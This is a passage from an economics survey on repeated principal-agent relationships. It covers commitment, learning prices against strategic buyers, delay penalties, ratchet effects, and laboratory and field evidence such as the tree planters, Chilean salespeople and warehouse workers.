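*Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a regulator who can commit to a policy for the whole relationship. If the firm's costs never change, her best long-term contract repeats the best one-shot contract every period. She learns the firm's costs from its first choice but does not use them to change the later terms.

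A short proof by Devanur and colleagues, applied to the supplier, shows that no two-round plan can earn the principal more than 40. Suppose one did. She could turn it into a one-shot contract by asking the supplier for his cost, working out what the plan would lead to in each round, and tossing a coin to decide which round's quantity and payment to carry out. Each player's expected payoff would be half of what the plan gives over two rounds, so the supplier would have the same reasons to be honest and the principal would average more than 20. That is impossible, because 20 is the most she can earn in a one-shot deal.

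If the second round counted half as much as the first to both players, she would choose the first round with probability 2/3. The proof fails if they discount the future differently, because no single set of probabilities then reproduces both players' payoffs. It also requires the supplier's cost to stay the same. When costs change, Baron and Besanko find that the best policy depends on how well today's cost predicts tomorrow's.

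The limit of 40 also applies to a principal who cannot commit, because one who can commit could promise to act the same way. She therefore gains nothing from what she learns if the supplier is as patient as she is. If he ignored the future, she could earn 20 in the first round and 25 in every later one. The savings predicted for the learning algorithms come from agents who do not look ahead.

Freixas and colleagues also note that a planner always gains from committing, and ask why planners rarely do. One possible reason is that a planner's successor may not feel bound by her promises. Another is that a long-term plan for a whole economy is expensive to design, especially if it has to specify how she will respond to everything else she may learn about the firm.

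### Smaller promises

Suppose a seller deals with one buyer for 100 days, and his valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she can commit, she charges ½ every day and earns 25 in total on average. If she cannot, her total revenue stays below a fixed amount however many days they trade. Devanur and colleagues study a seller who can promise only that she will not raise the price after a purchase, as internet and telephone companies do in annual contracts. She earns about √(n/2) over n days, or 7 over 100 days. The promise removes the buyer's fear that a purchase will lead to a higher price, but he may still refuse to buy in the hope of a lower one.

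An agent's promise can help too. Baron and Besanko (1987), in *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship*, consider a firm that agrees not to quit as long as the regulator's later terms would not cause a loss for the type it claimed to be. In the supplier example, this promise stops the high-cost supplier from taking the first payment and quitting. If he accepted 36 for 8 units, he would then have to make another 8 for 16 and lose 16 on them. The principal can therefore separate the types with the efficient 8 units, and her total rises from 38.5 to 39.

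A principal with many agents can also make her promises more credible. In the model of Ekmekci and colleagues, low-cost agents reveal themselves a few at a time, and everyone can see whether she keeps her word. If she cheats one of them, the others stop revealing themselves. She therefore pays each agent a rent for several rounds after he reveals himself and only then cuts his pay to his cost. She would rather pay the rent all at once, which would leave her less to promise, but a large first payment would attract high-cost agents who planned to take it and leave.

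When everyone is patient, the prospect of further revelations gives the principal a reason to keep her promises only if she gains more from those revelations than she loses by keeping the promises. With a single agent, she has no such reason. Ekmekci and colleagues cite a result by Gerardi and Maestri that very patient parties in the single-agent case end up with pooling unless high-cost agents are rare.

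### A fixed fee in the three-action example

A principal who can commit does not have to estimate the agent's preferences from his choices. Take the example with s = (0, 4, 3) and θ = (1, 8, 2), and suppose that she knows θ but not s. She fixes these payments for good:

π_a = max(θ_a − 6, 0).

The principal therefore pays 2 for action 2 and nothing for the others. The agent's totals for the three actions are 0, 6 and 3, so he takes action 2 and earns 6. Action 2 is worth 8 to her, so she keeps 8 − 2 = 6. In effect, he pays her a fee of 6 out of that 8 and keeps the remaining 2.

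When the principal fixes the payments, the agent gains nothing by feigning, however patient he is. Her offers never respond to his choices, so the best action for this round is also the best for the whole relationship. If she learned from his choices instead, she would eventually keep almost 8 a round from an honest agent, about 2 more than with fixed payments, but little more than 1 from an agent who earned the maximal extra rent, about 5 less than with fixed payments. A principal who announces IPA and sticks to it has also committed herself, but to acting on the agent's answers, which gives him a reason to falsify them.

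The principal has to choose the fee from her beliefs about s. An agent will take a paid action only if it leaves him with at least M, so the highest fee he will pay is W − M. For this agent the highest fee is 8, and any lower fee leaves him a rent over M. At a fee of 8 or more she pays him nothing, but he still takes action 2 because he likes it best. However, she cannot tell him apart from an agent with s = (6, 4, 3), who prefers action 1 and must be paid 2 to switch to action 2. For that agent W − M is only 6, and he will refuse a paid action at any higher fee.

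| Fee | Payment for action 2 | If s = (0, 4, 3): agent earns, she earns | If s = (6, 4, 3): agent earns, she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4, 8 | 6, 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |

The table assumes that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal wants. A fee of 6 is better for her than a fee of 8 if the first kind of agent makes up less than five sevenths of the population. The first kind of agent then keeps a rent of 2 over M because he might have been the second kind.

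### When she must learn her own rewards too

The fixed payments depend on θ, so a mistake about θ can cost the principal in every round. If she wrongly believed that action 3 was worth 12 to her, she would fix a payment of 6 for it. The agent would take action 3 and earn 9, and she would lose 4 each time.

She could learn θ first and fix the payments afterwards. If she knows that any two of the agent's rewards differ by at most 6, a payment of just over 6 will persuade him to take any action, so she can try each of the three actions 100 times without knowing what he prefers. She earns about −5, 2 and −4 a round from them, or about −700 in total. The fixed payments would have earned her 1,800 over the same 300 rounds. Refusing to try an action would not help him if she has promised never to pay for an action he has refused.

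In a long relationship, 100 trials are too few. Each extra trial costs her about 8, while the error in her estimates, and so in her later payments, shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of trials. If she chooses the number of trials to balance these losses, her total loss compared with knowing θ grows like T^(2/3), faster than the roughly √T that IPA achieves with honest agents.

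The principal could avoid estimating θ by paying the agent whatever she actually earns each round, minus 6. But he would then have to learn θ himself, and he would owe her money whenever she earned less than 6, which a clinic, for example, could hardly collect from its patients.

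## How patience and delay change the outcome

A principal who fixes her payments permanently gives up most of what she could learn. If she keeps adjusting her offers, she has to make sure the agent gains little by misleading her. His gain depends on how much he values later rounds. Most research on this question studies a seller who posts prices.

### A buyer as patient as the seller

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose valuation v is between 0 and 1. She announces her pricing algorithm, and he chooses the replies that earn him most over the whole game. Her regret over T rounds is vT minus her revenue. The buyer has a discount factor γ, and his horizon, T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + …, measures his patience. In a long game T_γ is about 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 his whole future counts as much as about 100 undiscounted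 rounds.

For any algorithm the seller announces, there is a buyer valuation v for which her regret is at least T_γ/12. As in the coin-toss proof for the supplier, the argument reduces the repeated game to a single sale, where no one price does well against every v. Suppose the chance that v is at least p is 1/(ep) for every p from 1/e to 1, where e is about 2.72. Any price in that range then has an average revenue of 1/e, or about 0.37, while v averages about 0.74, so the seller loses about 0.37 on average. This example raises the bound to 0.37T_γ. If the buyer does not discount, T_γ equals T, and the seller's average loss per round does not shrink toward zero as T grows.

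As with the supplier, no plan beats repeating the best one-shot price if the buyer is as patient as the seller. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) also lets the two discount the future differently. A seller who is less patient than the buyer should collect early. Suppose v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer's horizon is 10 rounds but the seller's is only 5. A constant price of ½ earns the seller 1.25 on average. If she instead offers what Vanunts and Drutsa call a "big deal", demanding 5 in the first round for the goods in every round, the same buyers accept and she earns 2.5 on average.

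The seller can profit from learning if the buyer is less patient than she is. Suppose there are two rounds, and the second counts half as much as the first to the buyer but equally to the seller. Her best first price is 0.48, followed by 0.57 if he accepts and 0.39 if he refuses. She earns 0.52 in total, compared with 0.50 from a constant price. A buyer with value v = 0.5 refuses 0.48 because he prefers to wait for 0.39, so even her best prices give some buyers a reason to mislead her about their value.

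### When a refusal pays

Consider a buyer with v = 0.8 who faces a price of 0.6. If he accepts, suppose the price stays at 0.6 for good. If he refuses for r rounds, it drops by d for good. Refusing pays if

γ^r (0.2 + d) > 0.2.

The table gives the price cut d at which refusing becomes worthwhile. "Never" means even a price of zero wouldn't make up for the wait.

| Buyer's γ | The price falls after 1 refusal | After 10 refusals | After 100 refusals |
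|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | Never | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.37 | Never |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.35 |

The seller can discourage the buyer from lying by making her price cuts small or by making him wait a long time for them. If accepting a price would also raise his later prices, as in a binary search, he has another reason to refuse it, so she needs even smaller cuts or longer waits.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proposes a rule that lowers the price in small steps. Over T rounds, the seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies it by b = √T/(1 + √T) after each refusal, and keeps it the same after an acceptance. In a game of a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1 per cent. A buyer with value v and discount factor γ holds out until the price reaches v(1 − γ)/(1 − γb), when he would lose more by waiting for another cut than he would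 gain from it. The seller's regret is at most of order T_γ√T, where T_γ is the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all rounds, so it is sublinear for any fixed γ below 1.

Even when the buyer is honest, price cuts that are too small leave the seller with many rounds without a sale, while cuts that are too large take the price below the buyer's value v, so she undercharges for the rest of the game. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proves that no algorithm that only lowers its price until the first sale can have regret below order √T.

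### Making the buyer wait

That paper's alternative is to search quickly but repeat every refused price for r rounds before lowering it. Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions with strategic buyer*, gives a simple condition for when a buyer will still lie. If he refuses a price p, he goes without the good for r rounds. At best, he can then buy in every round at p − δ, where δ is the largest price drop that refusing could bring. Accepting p is worth at least v − p to him, so he refuses only if

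v − p < γ^r (v − p + δ)/(1 − γ).

When γ^r is smaller than 1 − γ, this becomes

v − p < γ^r δ/(1 − γ − γ^r).

When γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, if the seller repeats a refused price for 30 rounds, the buyer refuses only when v is less than 0.074 above that price. Repeating it for 44 rounds reduces this margin to 0.011, so the seller can treat a refusal as nearly honest.

With this penalty, *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* reduces regret to order log T · log log T. Drutsa's algorithm reduces it to order log log T, which no algorithm can improve on even against a myopic buyer. The algorithm raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then repeats the refused price. Next, it offers the last price he accepted for many rounds, whatever he replies, so he has no reason to lie in those rounds. It then searches upwards again from that price in much smaller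 steps.

Unlike a binary search, Drutsa's algorithm sometimes charges more than a price the buyer has already refused. If a seller never did this, the buyer could lie a few times early on and get a lower price for the rest of the game, however long it lasted. Drutsa proves that when the seller does not know the number of rounds T in advance, an algorithm that never charges more than a refused price has linear regret for some valuation, even if it repeats refused prices.

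The table compares the two approaches over a million rounds for a buyer with v = 1. The last column is a guaranteed maximum.

| Buyer's γ | Price he holds out for under small cuts | Her regret under small cuts | Repeats per refused price | Bound on her regret with Drutsa's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9,000 | 29 | 210 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 90,000 | 528 | 3,400 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 7,598 | 48,000 |

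The buyer's patience matters far more here than the length of the game, because the seller repeats each refused price about T_γ log(2T_γ) times, while log log T barely grows as the game gets longer. But the seller has to know roughly how patient the buyer is, because if she repeats refused prices too few times, the condition no longer rules out profitable lies. She does not need to know this if she lowers the price in small cuts instead.

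Both approaches assume that v never changes. For a buyer whose valuation varies randomly from round to round, *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proposes alternating periods of exploration and exploitation. In each exploitation period, the seller charges the price that did best in the preceding exploration. The exploration has to last long enough that faking low demand throughout it would cost the buyer more than he would gain later. Ignoring logarithms, the seller's regret is of order T^α + T_γ^(1/α), where she chooses α between 0 and 1. With a million rounds (T) and a horizon of 100 (T_γ), the best α is about 0.58, and each term is about 3,000.

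### How impatient agents really are

Whether γ = 0.9 is realistic depends on the length of a round. Suppose a patient on statins values a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain now. His horizon is then about 490 weekly rounds, and under Drutsa's formula the clinic would have to repeat a refused offer for about 3,400 weeks, or 65 years, which is longer than the 40-year programme. Dealing more often would lengthen the wait. If an advertiser with the same annual discount bought 1,000 ad views a day, the seller would have to repeat a refused price for about 150 years.

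The algorithms therefore need buyers who are much less patient than ordinary interest rates imply. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* gives two reasons why advertisers may be this impatient. Someone who has just looked at a product is worth reaching quickly, and an ad for a film is almost worthless long after its release. But an advertiser would also pay less for an almost worthless view, so this looks more like a falling valuation than a discount on future profits. Vanunts and Drutsa mention that γ can also be read as uncertainty about how long the relationship will last. The seller faces that uncertainty too, and if she and the buyer discount equally, she goes back to repeating one price.

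### From prices to contracts

Results about prices also apply to some contracts. Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, considers a project that is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The agent chooses the probability of success at a cost that rises at an increasing rate, and the principal pays him a share of the proceeds. If she keeps a fraction p, he raises the probability until its marginal cost reaches 1 − p. Her average payoff is p times the probability of success, just as a seller's is p times the probability of a sale at price p. The fraction she keeps therefore acts as a price, and the probability the agent chooses acts as demand.

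If succeeding with probability a costs the agent a²/2, he chooses a = 1 − p. That is also the probability that a buyer accepts a price of p when v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best p is ½ in both cases and earns ¼. Under standard conditions, known pricing algorithms give the principal regret of order √(T log T) against a myopic agent.

A forward-looking agent may work less than he should when his share is low, so that she raises it. He can do this by small amounts, which makes him harder to catch than a buyer who can only accept or refuse. The principal can again respond by waiting. Suppose she ignores what happens in a round for the next ℓ rounds, and no later round can bring him an extra gain of more than 1. Distorting his effort today is then worth at most γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) to him. If a distortion of size x costs him at least λx²/2, where λ measures how quickly his marginal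 cost rises, he will not choose an x larger than

√(2γ^ℓ/(λ(1 − γ))).

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a delay of 100 rounds limits the distortion to 0.023, and a delay of 200 rounds to about 0.0001. The principal can treat such small distortions as errors in her data. Haghtalab, Lykouris, Nietert and Wei turned this idea into a general method in 2022, in which the principal uses an algorithm that tolerates small errors and reacts late, or only weakly, to each observation.

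Zuo uses their method to extend the contract result to a forward-looking agent. The agent's patience adds a regret term that is roughly proportional to T_γ and otherwise grows only like (log T)². Over a million rounds with λ = 1, and ignoring constants, the original term is about 3,700. The added term is about 1,700 for γ = 0.9 and 20,500 for γ = 0.99.

### When the principal knows neither party's rewards

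Wu and colleagues apply delay in a harder setting. The agent has a new private type in each round. The principal announces a menu that assigns a lottery over her actions to each type the agent might report. He reports a type, she draws her action from the matching lottery, and he then takes an action she cannot see. She observes only his report, the outcome and her own reward. She starts out knowing neither party's reward function, whereas he knows everything, including her algorithm.

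If she ignores each round's data for ℓ rounds, he will never make a report that costs him more than

2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

in the current round, where B is the largest possible reward. Wu and colleagues credit the idea to Golrezaei and colleagues. The principal can create the delay by repeating the same menu or by offering one in which every lottery is the same.

Once the agent's reports are nearly honest, the principal can use them to learn his preferences. Adding a constant to all his rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change his choices. When the principal has three possible actions, one number is therefore enough to describe each type's preferences, and Wu and colleagues represent it as an angle on a circle. She offers two lotteries that correspond to opposite points on the circle, and each type picks the closer one. If he picks the same one over many rounds, all his types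 must lie in that half of the circle. She then divides that half in two and tests each part. Because each round of tests halves the error, the number of rounds she needs grows only like a power of log T.

She then looks for the best menu. As in UCB, she is optimistic about her own unknown rewards, but she is cautious about his. She considers only menus that would make honest reporting strictly best for him under any preferences that are still plausible. She keeps each menu for ℓ + 1 rounds and uses only the data from the first round.

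Wu and colleagues prove that the principal's expected regret is at most C√T(log T)³ if the game is long enough. They assume, among other things, that every type occurs with positive probability, that no two types have the same or exactly opposite preferences, and that the agent always has a single best action. The principal does not need to know T or γ, because the delay grows as the game goes on and eventually becomes long enough for any γ below 1. The agent still earns the rent he would get for honest reports, because the benchmark used to measure regret already includes it.

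The game may have to be very long. For a million rounds, the paper's formulas set ℓ to 81 and the time spent learning the agent's preferences to more than 530,000 rounds. If γ is 0.9, a misreport can then lower his payoff by at most 0.004B. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 89B, which is uninformative because no report could lower his payoff by more than 2B. Reducing the limit to 0.01B would take more than 10¹⁶ rounds. The constant C grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and even with C = 1 the bound exceeds one unit per round until about the 24-millionth round. The result shows that a principal with almost no knowledge can eventually do well, but it provides little information about games short enough for people to play.

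### Replacing the agent

If each round brings a new agent, the agents have no reason to lie, as in the model of Scheid and colleagues, although agents with different preferences can still keep their static screening rents. The agents must also be separate, because a company that trades through many accounts still cares what the next account will pay. Some principals cannot replace the agent at all. A clinic, for example, cannot treat one patient by paying another.

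Some agents may be myopic even in a long relationship. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who cannot commit and does not know whether her buyer is myopic or forward-looking. One version has two rounds, no discounting, and v uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Seller and buyers | First price | Second price after a purchase | Second price after a refusal | Her average total |
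|---|---|---|---|---|
| She commits to one price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No commitment, all buyers myopic | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| No commitment, all buyers forward-looking | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Patel and colleagues find that when nearly all buyers are forward-looking, adding some myopic ones lowers the seller's revenue further. Myopic buyers refuse only when the price exceeds their valuation, so their presence makes a refusal a more believable sign of a low valuation. Forward-looking buyers therefore refuse more often. The seller switches to a high first price aimed at myopic buyers only when forward-looking buyers make up less than about 63 per cent of the population.

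The results change when the game has no end. Earlier work predicted that when all buyers are forward-looking and γ is at least ½, the seller would learn nothing and might give the good away in every round. Patel and colleagues show that this outcome cannot occur if some buyers are myopic. They also describe equilibria in which the seller earns a fixed fraction of what she could earn with commitment, as long as γ is not too close to 1. The fraction does not depend on how many buyers are myopic, and similar equilibria exist even when none are. How much she earns therefore depends partly on which equilibrium the players expect.

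### Letting agents compete

With at least two bidders, a seller can let their bids set the price. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if the seller never uses past bids, each bidder does best by bidding their true valuation. With two bidders whose valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she earns an average of 1/3 per item without learning anything. With a single buyer, she earns an average of 1/4 from the best posted price.

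The seller can raise her expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 by refusing all bids below ½. But if she has to learn the right minimum from past bids, the bidders again have a reason to bid low. Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, describe how strategic bidders can manipulate these minimum prices to their advantage. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) derives simple strategies for several buyers who face a seller that first estimates their valuations and then uses the estimates. Buyers can adapt the strategies to how much they know about the game.

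Competition therefore reduces the rent most reliably when the seller gives up the last part of the gain from learning. Competition also requires a second agent who wants the same item or can do the same job. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* notes that a substantial share of auctions on ad exchanges have only one bidder.

### Knowing the possible rewards in advance

In the three-action example, where s = (0, 4, 3) and θ = (1, 8, 2), the agent could earn 8 by feigning even if the principal knew that his rewards were 0, 3 and 4 in some order. That knowledge would lower his maximum extra rent from 7 to 4, but she could never detect the feigning by collecting more data, because his feigned rewards would fit what she knows.

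Her knowledge is worth more if she also commits to a fixed payment. Suppose all six orders are equally likely, and she always offers 1 for action 2 and nothing for the others. An agent who values action 2 at 3 or 4 takes it, assuming he breaks ties in her favour, and she keeps 7. An agent who values it at 0 takes his favourite action instead, which is worth 1.5 to her on average. Overall she averages 5.2, against 4 if she paid enough to persuade every type. The agent in the example now earns 5, a rent of only 1 over M. But one time in three she does not get action 2, although it would produce the largest surplus.

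### Buying information

A principal can also learn about the agent from someone else. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) studies one-shot games in which only the agent knows which of two situations he is in, and the principal commits to a rule for responding to his action. In the first example, not knowing the situation raises her expected cost from 1 to 2.6 and lowers his from 3 to 2.6. She loses 1.6 and he gains 0.4, so 1.2 of surplus is lost.

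In their second example, her ignorance hurts both players.

| What the principal learns | Her expected cost | The agent's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| What the agent discloses, which is everything | 1 | 1.75 |

The paper also lists the agent's cost in the first row as 1.75, but solving the example gives 2. The agent therefore has a reason to tell the principal the truth. In the first example he has no such reason, and she learns nothing from him. Disclosure also requires him to commit to a reporting rule before he knows his situation, since otherwise he could decide what to reveal after learning it.

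If the principal cannot rely on the agent, she can pay for a signal, and more informative signals cost more. In the second example, a perfect signal would cost 2 and save her only 1. She buys a less accurate one instead, and her total cost falls from 2 to 1.88.

Buying information could be more attractive in a long relationship, a case Velicheti and colleagues do not study. If the agent's situation never changed and both players repeated the one-shot game, a perfect signal would pay for itself after two rounds. It would also give the agent no reason to distort his choices, as long as he could not influence the signal's source.

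## What experiments and markets show

How much rent an agent keeps depends on how far ahead he looks and how well he can choose which preferences to feign. Economists have tested both mainly by looking for the ratchet effect. Many people hold back when they see that good performance will hurt them later, but they often fail to see that it will.

### Hiding ability in the laboratory

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and managers play the parts of firms and planners. A productive firm could avoid a tougher target by producing as little as an unproductive one. Players learned this only gradually, and some never did. Multiplying the payments by five increased strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of real planners and managers also increased it among the managers, who knew the situation from their jobs,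 but hardly affected the students.

An agent has reason to hide his productivity only if the principal would use the information. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri in which most agents revealed their productivity straight away. The principals rarely responded by raising the quota, so the agents lost little by being honest.

Competition can also remove a worker's reason to hide his ability. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which a worker chose high or low output in each period, and the firm chose how much to charge him for the job. Many able workers chose low output at first. This behavior nearly disappeared when firms or workers had to compete. If other firms would bid for an able worker, his employer can't take away everything he gains from his ability,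 so he has less to lose by revealing it.

Cardella and Depew tested the effect with real work. Their participants put fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents a letter in the first. In some groups, the rate fell to 10 cents in the second period if output in the first exceeded 29 letters, which about three quarters of people could manage.

| What happened to the rate | Participants | Average output, first period | Share who made 29 or fewer |
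|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed at 20 cents | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| It halved for anyone who made more than 29 | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| It halved for a group of seven if four or more made more than 29 | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same group rule, after a three-minute discussion | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

Assuming ability was similar across the groups, about 62 per cent of the workers who could have beaten the individual limit chose not to. Under the group rule, each worker preferred to let others hold back, and almost nobody did. Letting workers talk first restored some of the restraint, although nobody could check who kept to an agreement.

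A worker with average output in both periods would earn about $11.40 by working at full speed and $14.70 by holding back to 29 letters. But people who faced the individual limit averaged 39.8 letters in the second period, compared with 43.6 for another 51 participants whose rate halved whatever they did. Cardella and Depew conclude that those who held back had learned less from practice. If the average worker's second-period output also dropped to 39.8, his gain from holding back would shrink from about $3.30 to $2.40. The bandit models leave out this loss because practice in them improves the agent's estimates but not his rewards.

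The experimenters announced the limit and the penalty in advance, so nobody had to guess how a principal would react. The results show that people will hide their ability when they know exactly how much to hide. Each person played only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would get better at hiding it.

### What tree planters gained

The closest thing to a measured rent comes from a Canadian tree-planting firm that pays planters by the tree, at a higher rate on difficult land. *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) describes an experiment in which the manager picked pairs of equally difficult blocks. On one block of each pair, he fixed the rate at 16 cents as usual. On the other, he told the planters that he hadn't had time to inspect the land, so they would start at 16 cents and he would raise the rate, backdated to the first day, if they planted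 less during a trial of two or three days than on the matching block. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

On both blocks output fell during the trial, and the manager raised the rate to 20 cents.

| | Long block, 8 planters | Short block, 15 planters |
|---|---|---|
| Trees per day at a fixed 16 cents | 1,821 | 1,667 |
| Trees per day during the trial | 1,246 | 1,566 |
| Trees per day after the trial | 1,650 | 1,910 |
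| Daily pay at a fixed 16 cents | $291 | $267 |
| Average daily pay with the backdated rise | $306 | $359 |

The last row combines the trial with the days after it, over the ten days originally planned for the long block and the six days worked on the short one. On the long block, planters earned 5 per cent more for planting 16 per cent fewer trees. On the short block, they earned 35 per cent more for planting 8 per cent more trees. The baseline is what they earned on similar land when they had no reason to mislead the manager. The difference is therefore an extra rent in money, which excludes the effort they saved or added.

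Any drop below the matching block's average would have met the manager's condition, but the planters on the long block cut output by almost a third. He hadn't said how large the rise would be, so they may have hoped that a bigger drop would bring a bigger rise. Their output also stayed below its old level after the rise. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have feared exposing the earlier slowdown, or been content with what they were already earning.

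After adjusting for weather, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that output fell by 15 per cent on the short block and 40 per cent on the long one. The 40 per cent is misleading because it is measured against the constant in their regression; measured against the planters' normal output, the drop is 31 per cent. The difference between the blocks fits the theory that agents hold back more when they have longer to benefit. But the long block also had a smaller crew, which may have found it easier to coordinate.

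The experiment used small groups at one firm. The manager already knew how difficult the land was and followed a rule instead of learning. The experiment therefore measures what the planters could gain from a principal who acted as if she believed them.

### Sales goals in Chile

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, study about 600 salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Around half of their pay depends on how their monthly sales compare with a goal. In part of the company, supervisors used to set the goals, and some raised them much more than others after a good month. In August 2016, the company put everyone on one formula:

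goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales a year ago.

The weights add up to 1, so each extra crate sold raises later goals by one crate in total. This was still an improvement for salespeople with a demanding supervisor, but it was worse for others. Comparing the two groups, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing the ratchet by one standard deviation raised sales by 19 per cent on average. Going from no ratchet to some reduced sales twice as much as going from an average ratchet to a strong one. Salespeople responded immediately, whatever their level of education.

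Daily records also show salespeople slowing down as they approach the month's goal. Their sales were 8 per cent lower than usual after they reached 80 per cent of the goal, and 27 per cent lower after they passed 120 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between supervisors, because sales beyond 125 per cent of the goal earn no further commission. In the supervisor comparison, the commission scheme was the same before and after the change.

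Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a dynamic model to show that tests common in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where there is none. The Chilean study has the advantage of a lasting change that the salespeople did not choose, but it measures the sales the company lost, not what its salespeople gained. To calculate their rent, a researcher would also need to know how much they disliked the extra work and what goals they would have faced if they had never held back.

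### Warehouse workers who did not hold back

Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, found almost no ratchet effect in a much larger experiment. A warehouse firm paid bonuses based on a worker's speed relative to a target. It randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups. In one group, each worker's next three-week target was the average of their own current speed and that of experienced colleagues. In the other group, the next target did not depend on the worker's own speed.

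A worker who understood this should have slowed down a little. If he was already working at the pace that suited him best, the effort he saved by slowing slightly would roughly make up for the bonus he lost, and he would get an easier target afterwards. Abeler and colleagues estimated, from the workers' response to ordinary bonuses, that the workers should have slowed by at least 5.5 per cent. The workers slowed by 0.1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers estimated that this mistake cost each worker the equivalent of at least 6 per cent of the average weekly bonus.

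In a second trial, with 1,447 workers, some workers' speed set the following month's targets for everyone. Even after ten months of experience, those workers were only about 1 per cent slower than the rest.

To find out why, Abeler and colleagues paid 430 of the warehouse workers to click a button online. Workers again barely held back effort under a scheme like the one in the warehouse, but they came close to the best response under a simpler scheme, which subtracted their earnings in one period from their earnings in the next. When asked how best to work, 44 per cent of those under the simple scheme mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 19 per cent under the complicated one. Impatience and fear of dismissal can't explain the difference, since the later pay was only minutes away and nobody could lose their job.

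The workers were not necessarily worse off overall for missing the opportunity. Abeler and colleagues calculate that if everyone had understood the scheme, the firm might have set targets so high that nobody earned a bonus.

### Are agents myopic, and can they find the best feint?

| Study | Baseline | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Best output if there were no later period | Hiding |
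| Charness and colleagues | The same kind of game with competition | Hiding |
| Cardella and Depew | Other people's output at a fixed rate | Hiding, with a rough estimate of the gain |
| Bellemare and Shearer | The same planters on similar land at a fixed rate | Extra rent in money, ignoring effort |
| Bojilov and colleagues | Sales under a weaker or stronger ratchet | Lost output |
| Abeler and colleagues | Workers whose speed did not affect their next target | A missed gain, estimated from a model |

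A principal should not assume that ordinary people are myopic. Most of the envelope stuffers who could gain by holding back did so, and the planters on the long block slowed down on the first day. The warehouse workers did behave myopically, but not because they were impatient. In the model of Abeler and colleagues, a worker who notices only part of the effect of his current work on his later pay behaves as if he discounted that pay more heavily. A complicated payment rule can therefore protect a principal much as a delay does.

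That protection is fragile because someone can explain the rule to the agents. A union at the Chilean company described its goals as a "brake on sales" in negotiations with management. A large agent, such as the company that pools batteries, may understand the rule without an explanation.

The assumption that agents can compute the best feint has less support. When the experimenters announced a limit of 29 letters, 36 per cent of participants stopped at 28 or 29. The planters had to guess how the size of the rise depended on their output, and on the long block they gave up more than they needed to. The warehouse workers had a formula and mostly ignored it. The agent in the three-action example faces a harder problem than any of these people did, because it must choose a whole set of false rewards, so the maximum extra rent, W − M − min θ, is better treated as an upper bound than as a prediction.

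### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly calculates an agent's rent while both sides learn. An experimenter could do so by choosing the rewards. Suppose participants choose among three tasks with s = (0, 4, 3) and θ = (1, 8, 2), and their rewards vary randomly around these means. An algorithm sets the payments for 200 rounds without knowing s or θ. A binary search like the one in IPA would take 24 rounds, leaving 176 to see whether a participant had misled the algorithm.

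The experimenter knows that M is 4, so she can calculate the rent over M in every round as s_A + π_A − 4. Using the means instead of the rewards drawn removes most of the effect of luck. To find the extra rent, she can run the same algorithm with a simulated agent who has the same rewards and chooses honestly. If a participant averages 7 a round and the simulated agent averages 4.2, his rent over M is 3 and his extra rent is 2.8, out of a possible 7. If she draws s from a distribution given to the algorithm, she can also compare his payoff with the static screening rent.

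Some participants would know s, and others would have to learn it by trying the tasks. It would be hard to tell whether a learner was feigning or had made a mistake. The experimenter could regularly ask learners what they think each task is worth, pay them for accurate answers and promise not to pass the answers to the algorithm. A learner who turns down the option he rates highest is either feigning or exploring. A comparison group could receive offers recorded from earlier sessions, which their choices can't affect. They would have no reason to feign, so their choices would show how often honest learners explore or make mistakes. The experimenter could then program the simulated agent to explore and make mistakes at the same rates.

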